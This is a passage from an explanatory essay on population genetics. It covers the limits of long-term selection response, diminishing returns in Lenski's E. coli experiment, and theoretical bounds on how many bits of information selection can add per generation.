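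Most estimates of V_M come from bristle numbers in fruit flies and cluster around a thousandth of the variance caused by the environment. Hill used this figure to examine an experiment by Hollingdale and Barker, who selected flies from a uniform stock for 20 generations. The formula predicts a first response of 0.0014 bristles, which is far too small to measure, and a total of about 0.28 bristles by generation 20, compared with an observed total of 0.27.

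If Hollingdale and Barker had continued for several hundred generations, the predicted rate would have approached 0.4 bristles per generation. Hill printed 0.20, apparently because he left out the factor of 2. Short experiments of this kind had encouraged geneticists to ignore new mutations, but Weissman and Barton note that even completely uniform populations respond to selection after an initial delay.

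The formula cannot hold for arbitrarily large populations. Hill warns that such populations would take an extremely long time to reach the steady rate, that the same mutations would arise repeatedly, and that the population might already have used the best ones. The steady rate also requires later mutations to be as useful as early ones.

### Genes on the same chromosome

Robertson's and Hill's calculations leave out linkage, the joint inheritance of genes on the same chromosome. Robertson suspected that linkage would favour keeping somewhat fewer than half the animals, because the same amount of selection achieves more when spread over more generations, which give more chances for crossovers. According to Hill, later calculations for standing variation found that linkage had rather small effects, especially in species with many chromosomes.

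Over very long periods, linkage can change the result more fundamentally. *Singular effect of linkage on long term genetic gain* (Tourrette and Martin, 2024) studies an idealized, infinitely large population in which infinitely many genes affect a trait. This population has no drift, and selection hardly changes the frequency of any single gene.

If the genes are inherited independently, this population improves by the same amount every generation. Selection makes the chosen parents more alike in their total score, but they reach that score with different combinations of genes, so mixing those combinations produces offspring whose scores differ again. In the model, selection removes all variance in the score, and reproduction then restores half of the original variance each generation.

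Tourrette and Martin placed the genes along a single chromosome and let each new chromosome inherit one half from each of two parents. Long stretches are inherited intact, so crossovers cannot release all the differences hidden within them. The gain per generation falls towards zero, though earlier researchers expected it to settle at a lower constant value.

The total still grows without limit because the gain falls so slowly. Similarly, the terms of the sum 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … shrink to zero, but the sum eventually exceeds any number. In a real herd, drift and the finite number of genes would eventually stop progress from standing variation. The model matters more for very large populations, where it removes one reason to expect steady gains without new mutations.

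### Experiments with flies, mice and maize

The broadest comparison of Robertson's theory with data comes from a 1990 paper by Weber and Diggins, who also selected fruit flies for tolerance to alcohol vapour at two population sizes. They collected experiments on maize, mice and fruit flies and divided the response over 50 generations by the response in the first. With standing variation alone, this ratio should be

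2Ne × (1 − e^(−50/(2Ne))),

which is about 18 for an effective size of 10, 44 for 100 and 49 for 1,000.

*Can quantitative and population genetics help us understand evolutionary computation?* reports that the observed responses were about 10–20% below the prediction. The shortfall probably arose because selection fixed some variants with large effects, which removes variance faster than drift alone. Including new mutations made little difference to the prediction over 50 generations. The agreement is impressive for such a simple theory, since the genes' effects were probably not additive.

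These results support the predicted loss of variance in small populations, but they are weaker evidence for the predicted limit in large ones. With an effective size of 1,000, the theory predicts an eventual total of 2,000 times the first generation's response, with less than 3% of it occurring within 50 generations. At that size, the comparison mainly tests whether the response stays roughly constant for 50 generations.

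*Increased Selection Response in Larger Populations* (1990) describes a companion experiment on the height of fruit flies' wing tips. The experiment ran replicated lines of 40, 200 and 1,000 selected parents for 55 generations, and the larger populations responded more to selection.

Robertson assumed that the effective size of freely mating fruit fly populations is about 55% of the number of parents. On that assumption, lines of the three sizes should gain about 31, 49 and 54 times their first response over 55 generations. The largest lines should gain about 70% more than the smallest but only 10% more than the middle ones, even though the limits for the three sizes are 44, 220 and 1,100 times the first response.

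An earlier experiment varied selection intensity as well. Jones, Frankham and Barker (1968) selected fruit flies for bristle number for 50 generations, with four intensities and three population sizes. They plotted the total response against Ne × i, the quantity that should determine the limit, and drew a curve that flattened. Hill thought a straight line would have fitted almost as well. He also cited a review of selection for growth in mice, in which Eisen found that total response rose linearly with Ne × i and questioned the theory's prediction of diminishing returns.

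Either new mutations or standing variation could explain a straight line, so we can't tell from its shape which source of variation produced it. New mutations contribute to the long-term rate in proportion to Ne × i. The theory also predicts a nearly straight line from standing variation alone if populations are too small to fix most of their useful variants.

An experiment by Yoo gives better evidence that new mutations contribute. He selected fruit flies for bristle number for up to 89 generations, with 50 pairs of parents. No line reached a plateau until about generation 80, when some appeared to stop responding. Between generations 50 and 80, the flies gained about 0.3 bristles per generation. Hill's formula predicts 0.4 from new mutations alone, with an effective population size of 70 and the best 20% as parents. The two figures are close, given how uncertain V_M is, although standing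 variation may still have contributed. In some of Yoo's lines the standard deviation rose along with the mean, so heritability could have fallen even while the gain stayed steady.

Breeders in the Illinois maize experiment have selected for oil content since 1896, and the maize also continued to respond for longer than a small fixed stock of variation would suggest. Hill cites reports from the 1970s of progress over more than 50 generations with no clear plateau. A population with an effective size of 10 should make over 90% of its total gain from standing variation within 50 generations, so the continued progress suggests a larger effective size, new mutations, or both. Hill also cites evidence that maize cobs in Mexico grew longer at an almost constant rate for 7,000 years, presumably for mainly genetic reasons.

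Small populations can also progress steadily for a while. *An integrative genomic analysis of the Longshanks selection experiment* describes mice selected for longer shinbones, with only 14–16 breeding pairs per generation and an effective population size of about 46. The mice were still responding steadily at generation 17. This is expected, because by Robertson's formula they had used only about 17% of the potential gain from standing variation.

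Other mouse lines, selected for wheel running or nest building, reached a limit much earlier, after about 20–25 generations, possibly because natural selection worked against the breeders' selection rather than because genetic variance had run out. Hill gives a similar explanation for lines selected for small body size, in which fertility can fall as body size decreases. A trait can also plateau because it reaches a physical bound, such as zero bristles on a fly or one egg a day from a hen.

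Robertson suggested a way to tell whether selection has fixed most of a line's useful variants or drift has removed many of them. If the line reaches half its total gain well before 1.4Ne generations, selection has probably fixed most of them. Another line from the same original population will then have fixed mostly the same variants, and crossing the two should add little. If drift has been more important, each line will have lost different useful variants, and selection can make further progress after a cross.

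## How the supply of improvements changes as a search advances

Once selection and drift have used up a population's original variation, further progress depends on new mutations. Hill's steady response and Yudkowsky's linear total continue only if small changes to a good design yield as many improvements, of the same sizes, as small changes to a poor one. In Richard Lenski's long-running cultures of *E. coli*, improvements became scarcer and smaller as the bacteria adapted, though fitness was still rising after 60,000 generations.

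### From speed to total

In a small asexual population, where mutations fix one at a time, the speed of adaptation is 2NUs², where N is the population size, U is the beneficial mutation rate and s is the benefit of each mutation. If benefits vary, the average of their squares replaces s², so speed is proportional to a measure of neighbourhood variance. Halving every benefit therefore cuts the speed to a quarter.

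Suppose a search has already gained X, and its speed at that point is v(X). A small further gain dX takes dX/v(X) generations, so the time needed to reach X is

t = ∫ dX / v(X),

taken from zero to X. Good and Desai (2014), in *The impact of macroscopic epistasis on long-term evolutionary dynamics*, use an integral of this kind to work out how fitness rises when the benefits of mutations depend on the fitness already reached.

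If speed stays at its initial value v₀, the total improvement X after time t is v₀t. If neighbourhood variance shrinks in proportion to the remaining distance from a ceiling, X approaches that ceiling exponentially. If every benefit shrinks in proportion to the remaining distance, variance shrinks with the square of that distance, and X takes much longer to get close to the ceiling. Speed can also fall by the same factor for each equal gain, as v₀e^(−X/c), where c is the gain that reduces speed by a factor of e. Speed then never reaches zero, and X grows with the logarithm of time.

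The table shows the totals for a search that starts at 0.01 units per generation, with c = 50 units.

| Neighbourhood variance | Total after t generations | t = 1,000 | t = 10,000 | t = 100,000 | t = 1 million |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Constant | v₀t | 10 | 100 | 1,000 | 10,000 |
| Proportional to remaining distance | c(1 − e^(−v₀t/c)) | 9.1 | 43 | 50 | 50 |
| Proportional to its square | v₀t/(1 + v₀t/c) | 8.3 | 33 | 48 | 49.8 |
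| Falls exponentially with the gain | c ln(1 + v₀t/c) | 9.1 | 55 | 152 | 265 |

After 1,000 generations, the four totals are so close that they would be hard to distinguish in a short experiment. After a million, the total in the constant case is about 40 times the logarithmic total and 200 times the totals for the curves with a ceiling.

Logarithmic growth can also appear as a power law, depending on the units. If X is the natural logarithm of fitness w, the last row gives w = (1 + v₀t/c)^c, so fitness itself grows as a power of time.

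Shrinking variance also changes how much extra resources add to the total. In the logarithmic case, once the search is well under way, doubling the time adds about 0.69c. Doubling the population adds as much only if speed is proportional to population size. In the earlier asexual example, doubling a population of a million raised the speed by 12%, which would add only about 0.11c here.

### Fisher's geometric model

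In 1930, R. A. Fisher gave a geometric explanation for why improvements should be rarer near peak fitness. He pictured an organism as a point in a space with one dimension for each of its n traits. Fitness is highest at one point, the optimum, and falls with distance from it. A mutation moves the organism a distance r in a random direction.

If the organism is at distance z from the optimum, the mutation helps only if it points closely enough towards the optimum. The cosine of the angle between the two directions has to exceed r/(2z). With many traits, that cosine is approximately normally distributed around zero with a standard deviation of 1/√n, so the chance that a mutation helps is

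P ≈ 1 − Φ(r√n / (2z)),

where Φ(x) is the share of a standard normal distribution below x.

With 100 traits, a mutation of size 0.1 has a 31% chance of helping at a distance of 1 from the optimum. The chance falls to 16% at half that distance and 2.3% at a quarter of it. Having more traits also lowers the chance, because there are more ways to make something worse. At a distance of 1, the chance is 44% with ten traits and 6% with a thousand.

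Tiny mutations help almost half the time, wherever the organism is, but they add little and chance eliminates most of them. H. Allen Orr calculated how fast fitness rises under these conditions in *Adaptation and the cost of complexity* (2000). If fitness is e^(−z²/2), the remaining distance in log fitness is z²/2. For small mutations that fix one at a time, the formulas above give a speed of approximately

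(2NU r²/n) × (z²/2),

where U now counts all mutations, good and bad. Speed is therefore proportional to the remaining distance, as in the table's second row. It is also inversely proportional to the number of traits, and for larger mutations it falls even faster. Orr called this the cost of complexity: an organism with twice as many traits adapts at half the speed or less.

This penalty depends on the assumption that each mutation disturbs every trait and that the mutation's total size does not grow with the number of traits. If mutations typically change only a few traits, the penalty for adding unrelated traits is much smaller.

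Silander, Tenaillon and Chao (2007), in *Understanding the Evolutionary Fate of Finite Populations*, kept populations of a virus that infects bacteria so small that drift overwhelmed selection and fitness fell. The decline eventually levelled off, mainly because the rate of beneficial mutations rose steeply as fitness fell.

### Waiting for records

In Fisher's model, a small step leads to a design much like the last one. At the opposite extreme, every variant's fitness is an independent draw from one distribution, so the neighbours of a good design are no better on average than those of any other design. Distant jumps on a rugged landscape are roughly like this. Stuart Kauffman and Simon Levin analysed such searches in 1987.

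Progress then means breaking a record. Among n independent draws, each is equally likely to be the best, so the chance that the latest one sets a record is 1/n. If the current record came at draw n, there is a one-half chance that the next n draws will beat it. The typical wait therefore roughly doubles with each record. On average, a search sets about five records in its first 100 draws and only about nine more by the millionth.

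These counts are the same for any continuous distribution, but the size of each improvement depends on the distribution's tail. John and Seetharaman (2016), in *Exploiting the Adaptation Dynamics to Predict the Distribution of Beneficial Fitness Effects*, simulated asexual populations on landscapes of this kind. Successive successful mutations brought smaller gains when fitness had an upper limit, nearly constant gains when the tail was exponential, and larger gains when it was heavy. With an exponential tail, improvements stay the same size but take longer and longer to arrive, so the total gain grows with the logarithm of time.

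On such a landscape, extra generations help no more than extra individuals, because later draws do not build on earlier ones. With an exponential distribution, the best of 100 million draws is about 19 times the mean, regardless of the split between population size and number of generations.

### Diminishing returns and exhausted lists

Geneticists call it epistasis when a mutation's effect depends on the rest of the genome. In diminishing-returns epistasis, the same mutation helps a fitter organism less. For example, a mutation that halves the sugar a cell wastes would save 25% of the cell's sugar if it had been wasting half, but only 5% if it had been wasting a tenth.

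In the simplest version, every benefit is multiplied by 1 − X/c, the fraction of the distance to the ceiling that remains. If mutations A and B would separately add a and b to the ancestor's fitness, together they add a + b − ab/c, whichever comes first. Good and Desai point out that this is the only rule of its kind that gives the same final fitness in either order. This rule produces the hyperbola with a ceiling in the third row of the table.

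Improvements can also run out when mutations don't interact. Suppose an organism has a fixed list of useful mutations and can use each one once. Those with large benefits spread first, leaving those with smaller benefits. In Good and Desai's calculation with exponentially distributed benefits, speed eventually falls as the inverse cube of time, faster than on the hyperbola.

Conversely, strong interactions between mutations don't necessarily slow a search. Each success could replace all the remaining improvements with new ones of the same number and size. The next mutation would be hard to predict, but total improvement would still grow linearly. Yudkowsky's assumption is therefore about the distribution of effects, which can stay the same even when every mutation's effect changes.

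### Lenski's long-term experiment

Lenski founded 12 populations of *E. coli* from a common ancestor in 1988. Every day, his laboratory transfers 1% of each culture to fresh medium with a small amount of glucose, and the bacteria multiply a hundredfold, which takes about 6.6 generations. Every 500 generations, the researchers freeze samples of the bacteria, which stay alive and can later grow in the same flask as their descendants so that the researchers can count both.

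They measure fitness as the ratio of the two growth rates during this competition. A fitness of 1.7 means that the descendants double 1.7 times for each doubling of the ancestor. According to *What is adaptation by natural selection?* (2017), mutations with large benefits raised fitness in steps over roughly the first 2,000 generations, and then the increase slowed considerably.

Michael Wiser, Noah Ribeck and Lenski fitted two curves to the first 50,000 generations in 2013. One was a hyperbola with a ceiling:

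w = 1 + 0.7007t/(t + 4,431).

The other was a power law without one:

w = (1 + 0.00515t)^0.095.

Under the hyperbola, fitness can never exceed about 1.70. Under the power law, each doubling of time eventually multiplies fitness by about 1.07. Log fitness never stops growing under this law, though after 60,000 generations it grows only about 1/300 as fast as it did at the start.

Both curves fitted the data well, but the power law fitted better. Its predictions were stronger evidence in its favor. When the researchers fitted the curves to only the early data, such as the first 20,000 generations, the power law predicted the later gains accurately, while the hyperbola consistently underestimated them.

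Lenski, Wiser and colleagues (2015), in *Sustained fitness gains and variability in fitness trajectories*, then tested the predictions on another 10,000 generations. They ran more than 1,100 competitions with nine of the 12 populations. The other three no longer suited the standard test, in one case because the bacteria had evolved to live on citrate. They used a bacterium from generation 40,000 as the competitor because small differences are easier to measure between closely matched strains.

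All nine populations improved between generations 40,000 and 50,000, and again between 50,000 and 60,000. The average gain over the 20,000 generations was 5.1%. The power law had predicted 3.9% and the hyperbola 1.3%, so the hyperbola's prediction was clearly too low. The gain was slightly larger in the second interval (2.7%) than in the first (2.4%), but the difference could easily be due to chance.

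The fitted curves give a total gain of 65–72% after 60,000 generations, whereas the textbook chapter *Evolution as a Population-Genetic Process* gives 30%. The figures seem to differ because they use different units. Good and Desai measure the gain as the difference in growth per generation instead of the ratio, and on their scale the fitted curve gives 31% after 50,000 generations.

The scale used to measure fitness could also affect whether it seems to level off. Fink and Manhart (2026), in *Quantifying microbial fitness in high-throughput experiments*, simulate bacteria that gradually use their food less efficiently. The ancestor then has less time to grow in a shared flask, so the ratio of growth rates keeps rising even after the descendants' advantage per daily cycle has levelled off. But when they reanalysed Lenski's competitions, they found the same long-term trend per cycle as per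 generation. The scale did change the ranking of the 12 populations at almost every time point, including which was fittest overall.

### Counting the mutations

Although the power law fits well, fitness could still have a ceiling. Good and Desai show that even a finite list of mutations can produce a logarithmic rise in fitness over a limited period, if the mutations' benefits have the right distribution. Diminishing returns and the landscape of independent draws can do the same. To separate these explanations, Good and Desai also looked at how many mutations had accumulated.

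In six bacterial populations that had kept a normal mutation rate, almost two thirds of the fitness gain came in the first 5,000 generations, but about half the mutations came after generation 10,000. By generation 40,000, a typical bacterium carried about 60 mutations. At most about 30 of these should have been neutral, so selection was still fixing many beneficial ones after progress had slowed.

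The landscape of independent draws fails as an explanation because the fitted curve would allow only six or seven beneficial mutations in that time. The simplest finite list also predicts a pattern of accumulation that does not match. Wiser and colleagues' model, in which benefits shrink exponentially with fitness, can roughly reproduce both curves. In its original form, however, it implausibly requires more than a quarter of all point mutations to raise fitness by over 1%. A version that caps the largest benefits is more realistic.

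Good and Desai favour a simpler description with two phases. Fitness rises in an initial burst with diminishing returns, then follows a straight line over the last 40,000 generations. In this second phase, every 1,000 generations add 0.2% to fitness and about 1.1 mutations, so a typical successful mutation would add about 0.2%. The early data firmly rule out constant neighbourhood variance over the whole experiment, but the later data are compatible with a constant variance at a much lower level. Lenski and colleagues' results up to generation 60,000 show no slowing, but they are too noisy to rule out the small slowdown that the power law predicts.

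Benjamin Good and colleagues sequenced DNA from all 12 populations every 500 generations and tracked mutations as they became more or less common (*The dynamics of molecular evolution over 60,000 generations*, 2017). Beneficial mutations were still competing with each other after 60,000 generations, and selection acted on different genes at different times. In most populations, two lineages also coexisted for long periods and kept evolving, so the bacteria became part of each other's environment even though conditions in the flask were the same each day.

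### Measuring the neighbourhood

For *Changing fitness effects of mutations through long-term bacterial evolution* (2024), Alejandro Couce and his co-authors measured how mutations affect fitness in the ancestor and its descendants. They inserted a piece of DNA at more than 100,000 places in the genomes. Such an insertion usually disables a gene. They then let the mutants compete and used sequencing to track which became more common.

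As one population adapted, the share of insertions that were beneficial fell from 6.8% in the ancestor to 4.3% after 2,000 generations and 3.2% after 15,000, while the harmful share stayed at about 20%. A population with a different history gave very similar results.

The decline in beneficial mutations explains only part of the slowdown. Between generations 2,000 and 15,000, the share of insertions that were beneficial fell by a quarter, while the speed given by the fitted power law fell about sevenfold. If insertions are representative of other mutations, most of the slowdown would have to come from smaller benefits. But they may not be representative, because they rarely refine a gene's function. Couce and colleagues estimate that mutations that disable genes made up more than half of the early adaptive changes but only about a quarter in the long run.

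The set of beneficial mutations changed much faster than its size. Of the insertions that helped the ancestor, only 5.9% still helped after 2,000 generations, while about 77% had become neutral and 17% harmful. Redundancy can explain much of this, because once one mutation has switched off a process that reduces fitness, switching it off again gains nothing. But most of the mutations that helped at generation 2,000 had been neutral or harmful in the ancestor, so adaptation also created new opportunities for improvement.

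The benefits also came to follow an exponential distribution, which fitted well at generations 2,000 and 15,000 but clearly failed for the ancestor. This gives some support to Yudkowsky's assumption of an exponential tail, at least for populations already adapted to their surroundings, but contradicts his assumption that the neighbourhood stays equally rich.

Yeast shows a similar slowdown. *Mutational robustness changes during long-term adaptation in laboratory budding yeast populations* (2022) followed 12 populations, half in a rich medium and half in a less rich one at a higher temperature. Fitness rose in both environments, but more slowly over time. The average effect of a new mutation became worse in only one environment.

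Even one mutation's benefit may vary. *Frequency-dependent fitness effects are ubiquitous* (2025) measured five mutations from the early generations of Lenski's experiment, alone and in pairs, and found that their effects often depended on how common the mutants were. Adding up gains measured at a single frequency is therefore risky. Still, the sums have held up fairly well in Lenski's experiment, where Lenski and colleagues found that fitness predicted from contests with the ancestor correlated strongly (0.82) with fitness measured against the generation-40,000 bacterium.

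### What can widen the neighbourhood

New genes give selection more to work on. One of Lenski's populations evolved the ability to feed on citrate, which had been in the medium all along. Zachary Blount and colleagues traced this to a duplication that placed a copy of a transporter gene next to DNA that switches it on when oxygen is present. This gave the population a food source that the others could not use, and made further improvements in using citrate possible.

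Duplications can also make changes safer. In another of Lenski's populations, two duplicated regions covered about 325 genes. Couce and colleagues found that many genes in these regions that were essential to the ancestor had become dispensable, because the cell had a spare copy. A mutation that would once have been lethal could now persist and perhaps become useful, although most duplicates probably never acquire a use.

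A changing environment can restore the supply of improvements without new genes. In Fisher's model, if the optimum moves away as fast as the population approaches, the distance stays the same and so does the chance that a mutation helps. Traits can then keep changing in a straight line, as in Grafen's model of a moving optimum, though fitness may not rise.

A moving target can also change the neighbourhood. *Adaptive ratchets and the evolution of molecular complexity* (Röschinger, Morán-Tovar and colleagues, 2024) models short stretches of DNA or protein that must recognize a target molecule. Suppose a stretch of DNA needs at least ten more matching letters than a random sequence of the same length would have. A stretch of 14 letters then has to match at every position, so no mutation can improve it. A stretch of 24 letters needs only 16 matches, which leaves eight positions where a mutation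 could add a match.

If the target is constant, the extra letters bring no advantage and may be harmful. If the target keeps changing, as viruses do under attack from antibodies, Röschinger and colleagues find that selection favours adding letters more strongly than removing them. The longer sites also adapt faster. So far this result is theoretical and applies to recognition sites, and it may not extend to whole organisms.

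Some mutations occur more often than others. DNA letters fall into two chemical classes, and a change within a class is called a transition. Transitions make up about 54% of single-letter mutations in *E. coli*, compared with 33% if all changes were equally likely. Sane, Parveen and Agashe (2025), in *Mutation bias alters the distribution of fitness effects of mutations*, explain that a population uses up its beneficial transitions first. In theory, a strain whose copying errors favour changes between classes should therefore find more improvements, even on the same fitness landscape.

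Some of Lenski's populations evolved much higher mutation rates and then gained fitness faster, as Wiser and colleagues' model had predicted. A higher mutation rate lets a population find the available improvements sooner, but does not by itself increase their number.

Lineages with similar fitness can also differ in evolvability, their capacity for further adaptation. In 2011, Robert Woods and colleagues reported that in one of Lenski's populations, the bacteria whose descendants eventually took over were less fit at generation 500 than rivals that died out. When the researchers reran evolution from frozen samples, the eventual winners usually overtook the others again, because their genomes gave them access to better mutations. Neighbourhood variance therefore depends on both a population's fitness and how the population reached it.

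Selection can favor a slower but more evolvable lineage only if that lineage survives long enough to benefit. *An empirical long-term competition among natural yeast isolates* (2025) found that initial fitness mostly, but not entirely, predicted which strains did well in the long run.

### Peaks that selection may never reach

A population can also run out of improvements long before it reaches the best possible design. If mutations fix one at a time, it stops at a local peak, where any one mutation would lower fitness. Krug describes a study of five mutations in the gene for a bacterial enzyme that together make the bacteria highly resistant to an antibiotic. The mutations can occur in 120 orders, but only 18 raise resistance at every step.

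*Impact of population size on early adaptation in rugged fitness landscapes* (2023) reports that, on many landscapes, populations of intermediate size reach the highest first peaks on average. The populations it studies start from a random genotype and fix one mutation at a time. A large population may end on a low peak because it does not fix slightly harmful mutations and tends to take the steepest way up. In a small population, drift can fix such a mutation and open another route. Over very long periods, larger populations still end up with higher average fitness.

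If 100 sites each have a better variant whose advantage does not depend on the other sites, a population reaches the fitness peak after at most 100 improvements. But interactions between sites can make a mutation useful, then harmful, then useful again as other sites change, so the route may pass through an enormous number of genotypes. Artem Kaznatcheev used this argument in *Computational Complexity as an Ultimate Constraint on Evolution* (2019) to challenge biologists' frequent assumption that a population reaches some local peak fairly quickly.

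Kaznatcheev proved that this can happen even on landscapes with a single peak and a short uphill path to it. Selection acts only on differences between nearby variants, so it cannot identify the short path. If the length of the route it follows doubles with every two sites added, 100 sites could require about 10¹⁵ successive improvements. For some more rugged landscapes, he showed that no evolutionary process can find even a local peak quickly if a widely held conjecture in computer science is true.

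On these hard landscapes, fitness can keep rising for a practically unlimited time even though the number of genotypes is finite. Kaznatcheev also showed that the advantage of nearby mutants cannot fade exponentially fast there, and he connected this with the power law in Lenski's experiment. The connection is suggestive, but diminishing returns on a much easier landscape can produce a similar curve. His proofs show that hard landscapes are possible, but not how many organisms evolve on them.

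## How many bits selection can add per generation

Selection works through unequal reproduction, so a species with few surplus offspring has little capacity to spread available improvements. From the 1950s onwards, geneticists tried to calculate how much adaptation a given amount of unequal reproduction can produce, and then to express the answer in bits. Their early estimates were about one bit per generation. A more recent bound is higher by a factor of roughly the population size, but a population gets close to it only when selection on each gene is weak.

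### Haldane's cost of replacing a gene

J. B. S. Haldane's 1957 paper *The cost of natural selection* (reprinted in his *Selected Genetic Papers*, 1990) counts the deaths needed to replace one variant of a gene with a better one. Suppose carriers of the old variant survive at 1 − k times the rate of carriers of the better one. If the old variant has frequency q, selection kills a fraction kq of the population in that generation. These deaths would not occur if everybody already had the better variant.

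When k is small, q falls by about kq(1 − q) per generation. Dividing the deaths by the change they bring about gives 1/(1 − q), and k drops out. Stronger selection kills more individuals per generation, but for proportionally fewer generations. Adding up the deaths over the whole replacement gives

D = ∫ dq / (1 − q) = −ln p₀,

where p₀ is the starting frequency of the better variant and D is the number of deaths as a multiple of the population size.

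For a variant that starts at a frequency of one in 10,000 to replace the old one, selective deaths must total 9.2 times the population size. Starting at one in 100 would halve the total to 4.6 times, and starting at one in a million would raise it to 13.8 times. The strength of selection affects the total only when it is extreme. If every carrier of the old variant dies at once, the replacement takes one generation and the deaths about equal the population size.

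D is usually higher in organisms with two copies of each gene. If one copy of the better variant gives half the benefit, D doubles. If the variant is recessive, D can reach about 100, because a single copy gives no benefit and so selection has little effect while the variant is rare. Haldane took 30 as a typical value.

He then asked how often a species could sustain a gene replacement. One replacement every 300 generations, a rate he thought likely, would keep its fitness about 10% below the optimum. One every 43 generations would halve its reproductive capacity, and one every 7.5 would reduce it to 2%, which he considered hardly compatible with survival. At one replacement per 300 generations, two species that differ in 1,000 genes need at least 300,000 generations to diverge. Replacing a gene takes the same number of deaths whether its effect is barely visible or large.

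Haldane doubted that selecting several genes at once would help. Suppose a trillion bacteria contain three useful variants, each at a frequency of one in 10,000. By chance, about one cell has all three. For its descendants to take over, the number of selective deaths must be −ln(10⁻¹²), or 27.6, times the population size. That is three times the 9.2 for a single variant, so selecting all three together may be quicker, but it doesn't reduce the total number of deaths.

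Haldane expected that his conclusions would "probably need drastic revision". In *Natural selection and gene substitution*, Kimura and Crow report an objection from the mathematician William Feller, who argued that the true cost of replacing a gene may be much lower because Haldane ignored the resulting change in population size.

### From deaths to bits

Motoo Kimura converted this cost of selection into bits in *Natural selection as the process of accumulating genetic information in adaptive evolution* (1961). He defined genetic information as the negative logarithm of the probability that the same result would occur by chance. Without selection, a variant at frequency p₀ has probability p₀ of drifting to fixation, so selection that fixes it adds −log₂ p₀ bits.

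The information gained by replacing a gene, −log₂ p₀ bits, is Haldane's −ln p₀ in different units, where p₀ is the new gene's starting frequency. In the simplest case, with one copy of each gene per individual, selection adds 1/ln 2, or 1.44, bits for every population's worth of selective deaths. Replacing a gene from a starting frequency of one in 10,000 therefore adds 13.3 bits and requires selective deaths equal to 9.2 times the population size.

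Kimura estimated that gene replacements reduce fitness by 0.199 per generation, measured as a growth rate. Dividing by ln 2 gives about 0.29 bits per generation. He concluded that the ancestors of today's higher animals had accumulated around 100 million bits in the 500 million years since the Cambrian began. At one generation a year, 0.29 bits per generation would add up to about 140 million bits over that time.

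The often-quoted limit of one bit follows from the same formula. If a population doubles in each generation and selection removes half of it, the reduction in fitness is ln 2, which allows selection to add at most one bit.

Robert Worden derived a similar limit in 1995 for the traits of organisms instead of their genes. His measure depends on how narrowly a population's traits cluster, as he explains in a postscript also titled *A Speed Limit for Evolution* (Worden 2022). If half of a species has blue eyes and half has brown, and its descendants all have blue, the species has gained one bit. It also gains one bit if the standard deviation of body weight falls from 10 kg to 5 kg.

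Suppose each pair has n offspring on average, and two of them survive to replace their parents. Even if all the deaths fall on individuals without a certain trait, the trait can become at most n/2 times as common in one generation. The limit is therefore approximately

log₂(n/2) bits per generation.

Selection can add one bit per generation when each pair has four offspring, and three bits when each pair has 16. All traits share this total, so any single organ can gain only part of it.

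The short argument covers asexual reproduction without mutation. Worden spent most of his 1995 paper arguing that the limit also holds with recombination and in finite or divided populations, but he concedes that the mathematics was not rigorous. The limit applies only to long-term averages. For example, if a mutation switched off eye development in moles but left the genes for eyes intact, a later mutation could bring back the whole organ within a few generations.

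In *Natural Selection's Speed Limit and Complexity Bound* (2007), Yudkowsky used the one-bit limit to estimate how much information a genome can hold.

### MacKay's model

The physicist David MacKay challenged the limit in a 1999 paper and a 2003 textbook. In his model, a genome has G positions, each in a good or a bad state, and fitness is the number of good ones. The population doubles each generation, and the fitter half survives. Worden's formula would allow one bit per generation here.

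Without recombination, MacKay found a gain of up to roughly one bit. A simple calculation shows why it is so low. Let f be the fraction of positions that are already good, and u the average number of new mutations per child. A mutation flips a position, so when most positions are good it usually does harm, and the average child loses (2f − 1)u good positions. But the mutations also make the children differ, and once the population has settled into a steady pattern, keeping the better half adds about √u. The net gain per generation is

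√u − (2f − 1)u.

If three quarters of the positions are good, one mutation per child gives a net gain of half a position. Four mutations per child give no net gain, because the damage is four times as large but the benefit is only twice as large.

With recombination, selection can use differences that already exist. In a population of random genomes, the number of good positions has a standard deviation of √G/2. The better half averages 0.8 standard deviations above the mean, so the first generation gains about 0.4√G good positions. Mating then restores much of the spread for the next round. If positions mix freely and the population is large enough to keep its useful variants, the gain settles at about

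0.62 √(f(1 − f)G)

per generation. For a genome of 100 million positions, three quarters of them good, this is about 2,700 positions. Worden reports that MacKay's simulations still gave a gain of order √G when crossovers were unevenly spaced and when fitness included products of pairs of positions.

Recombination also allows a population to tolerate many more mutations. Suppose 90% of the 100 million positions are good. Without recombination, selection can offset about 1.6 mutations per child, according to the first formula. With recombination, selection adds about 1,900 good positions per generation, enough to offset about 2,300 mutations per child. In MacKay's model, recombination raises the tolerable number of mutations per child from about one to the order of √G.

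### Worden's reply

In a 2022 postscript, Worden rejects this result as irrelevant to real organisms. Among other complaints, he says that MacKay never properly defined information. Fitness in the model has only G + 1 possible values, so Worden argues that it can express at most about log₂ G bits.

That argument leaves out how likely each value is. The number of heads in 100 coin tosses also has only 101 possible values, but the chance of 100 heads is 2⁻¹⁰⁰, so by Kimura's measure a process that reliably produces 100 heads supplies 100 bits. Worden is right, however, that the number of good positions is a poor measure of information. In the first generation, MacKay's population gains about 4,000 good positions out of 100 million by keeping the better half of a set of random genomes, which is a one-in-two result and so supplies only one bit.

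The gain in information is much larger later on. For a genome with G positions, a run from random genomes to perfect ones takes about 2.5√G generations and produces G bits. With 100 million positions, that is 25,000 generations averaging 4,000 bits each, so MacKay's conclusion still holds under this measure.

Worden's main objection is that fitness is at least multiplicative rather than additive, like a product that becomes zero if any factor is zero. He argues this because a protein's shape depends on its whole sequence, and a cell's chain of chemical reactions fails if one enzyme does not work.

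Multiplying fitness contributions instead of adding them makes no difference by itself to MacKay's model. Selection in the model keeps the fitter half, so only the ranking of individuals matters, and ranking them by a product gives the same order as ranking them by the sum of the factors' logarithms. The difficulty comes from parts that work only in combination, because mating tends to separate them.

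MacKay claimed only that many small changes to an existing genome have effects that combine roughly linearly. This is reasonable for traits such as bristle number or oil content, where theories based on additive effects have predicted selection responses over dozens of generations fairly well. But the assumption is unreasonable for an entire genome that starts out random, since such a genome would not produce a living organism. The figure of thousands of bits per generation is therefore not an estimate for any real species, but this objection does not establish a general limit of one bit per generation.

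In a numerical example, Worden supposes that a new sense organ needs 40 bits of design and raises fitness by 20%. It evolves in ten stages of four bits, each raising fitness by 2%. By chance, one individual in 16 has the traits for the first stage, and that fraction takes about 130 generations to grow to a half. Ten stages take 1,300 generations, a rate of 0.03 bits per generation. Worden sees no way for sex to speed up the spread of a variant.

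But the total depends on the stages following one another. If each stage is useful by itself, recombination lets all ten spread at the same time, and the 40 bits take about 130 generations instead of 1,300. A thousand such variants spreading together would add about 30 bits per generation. (If each stage is useless until the one before it is complete, Worden's figure stands.)

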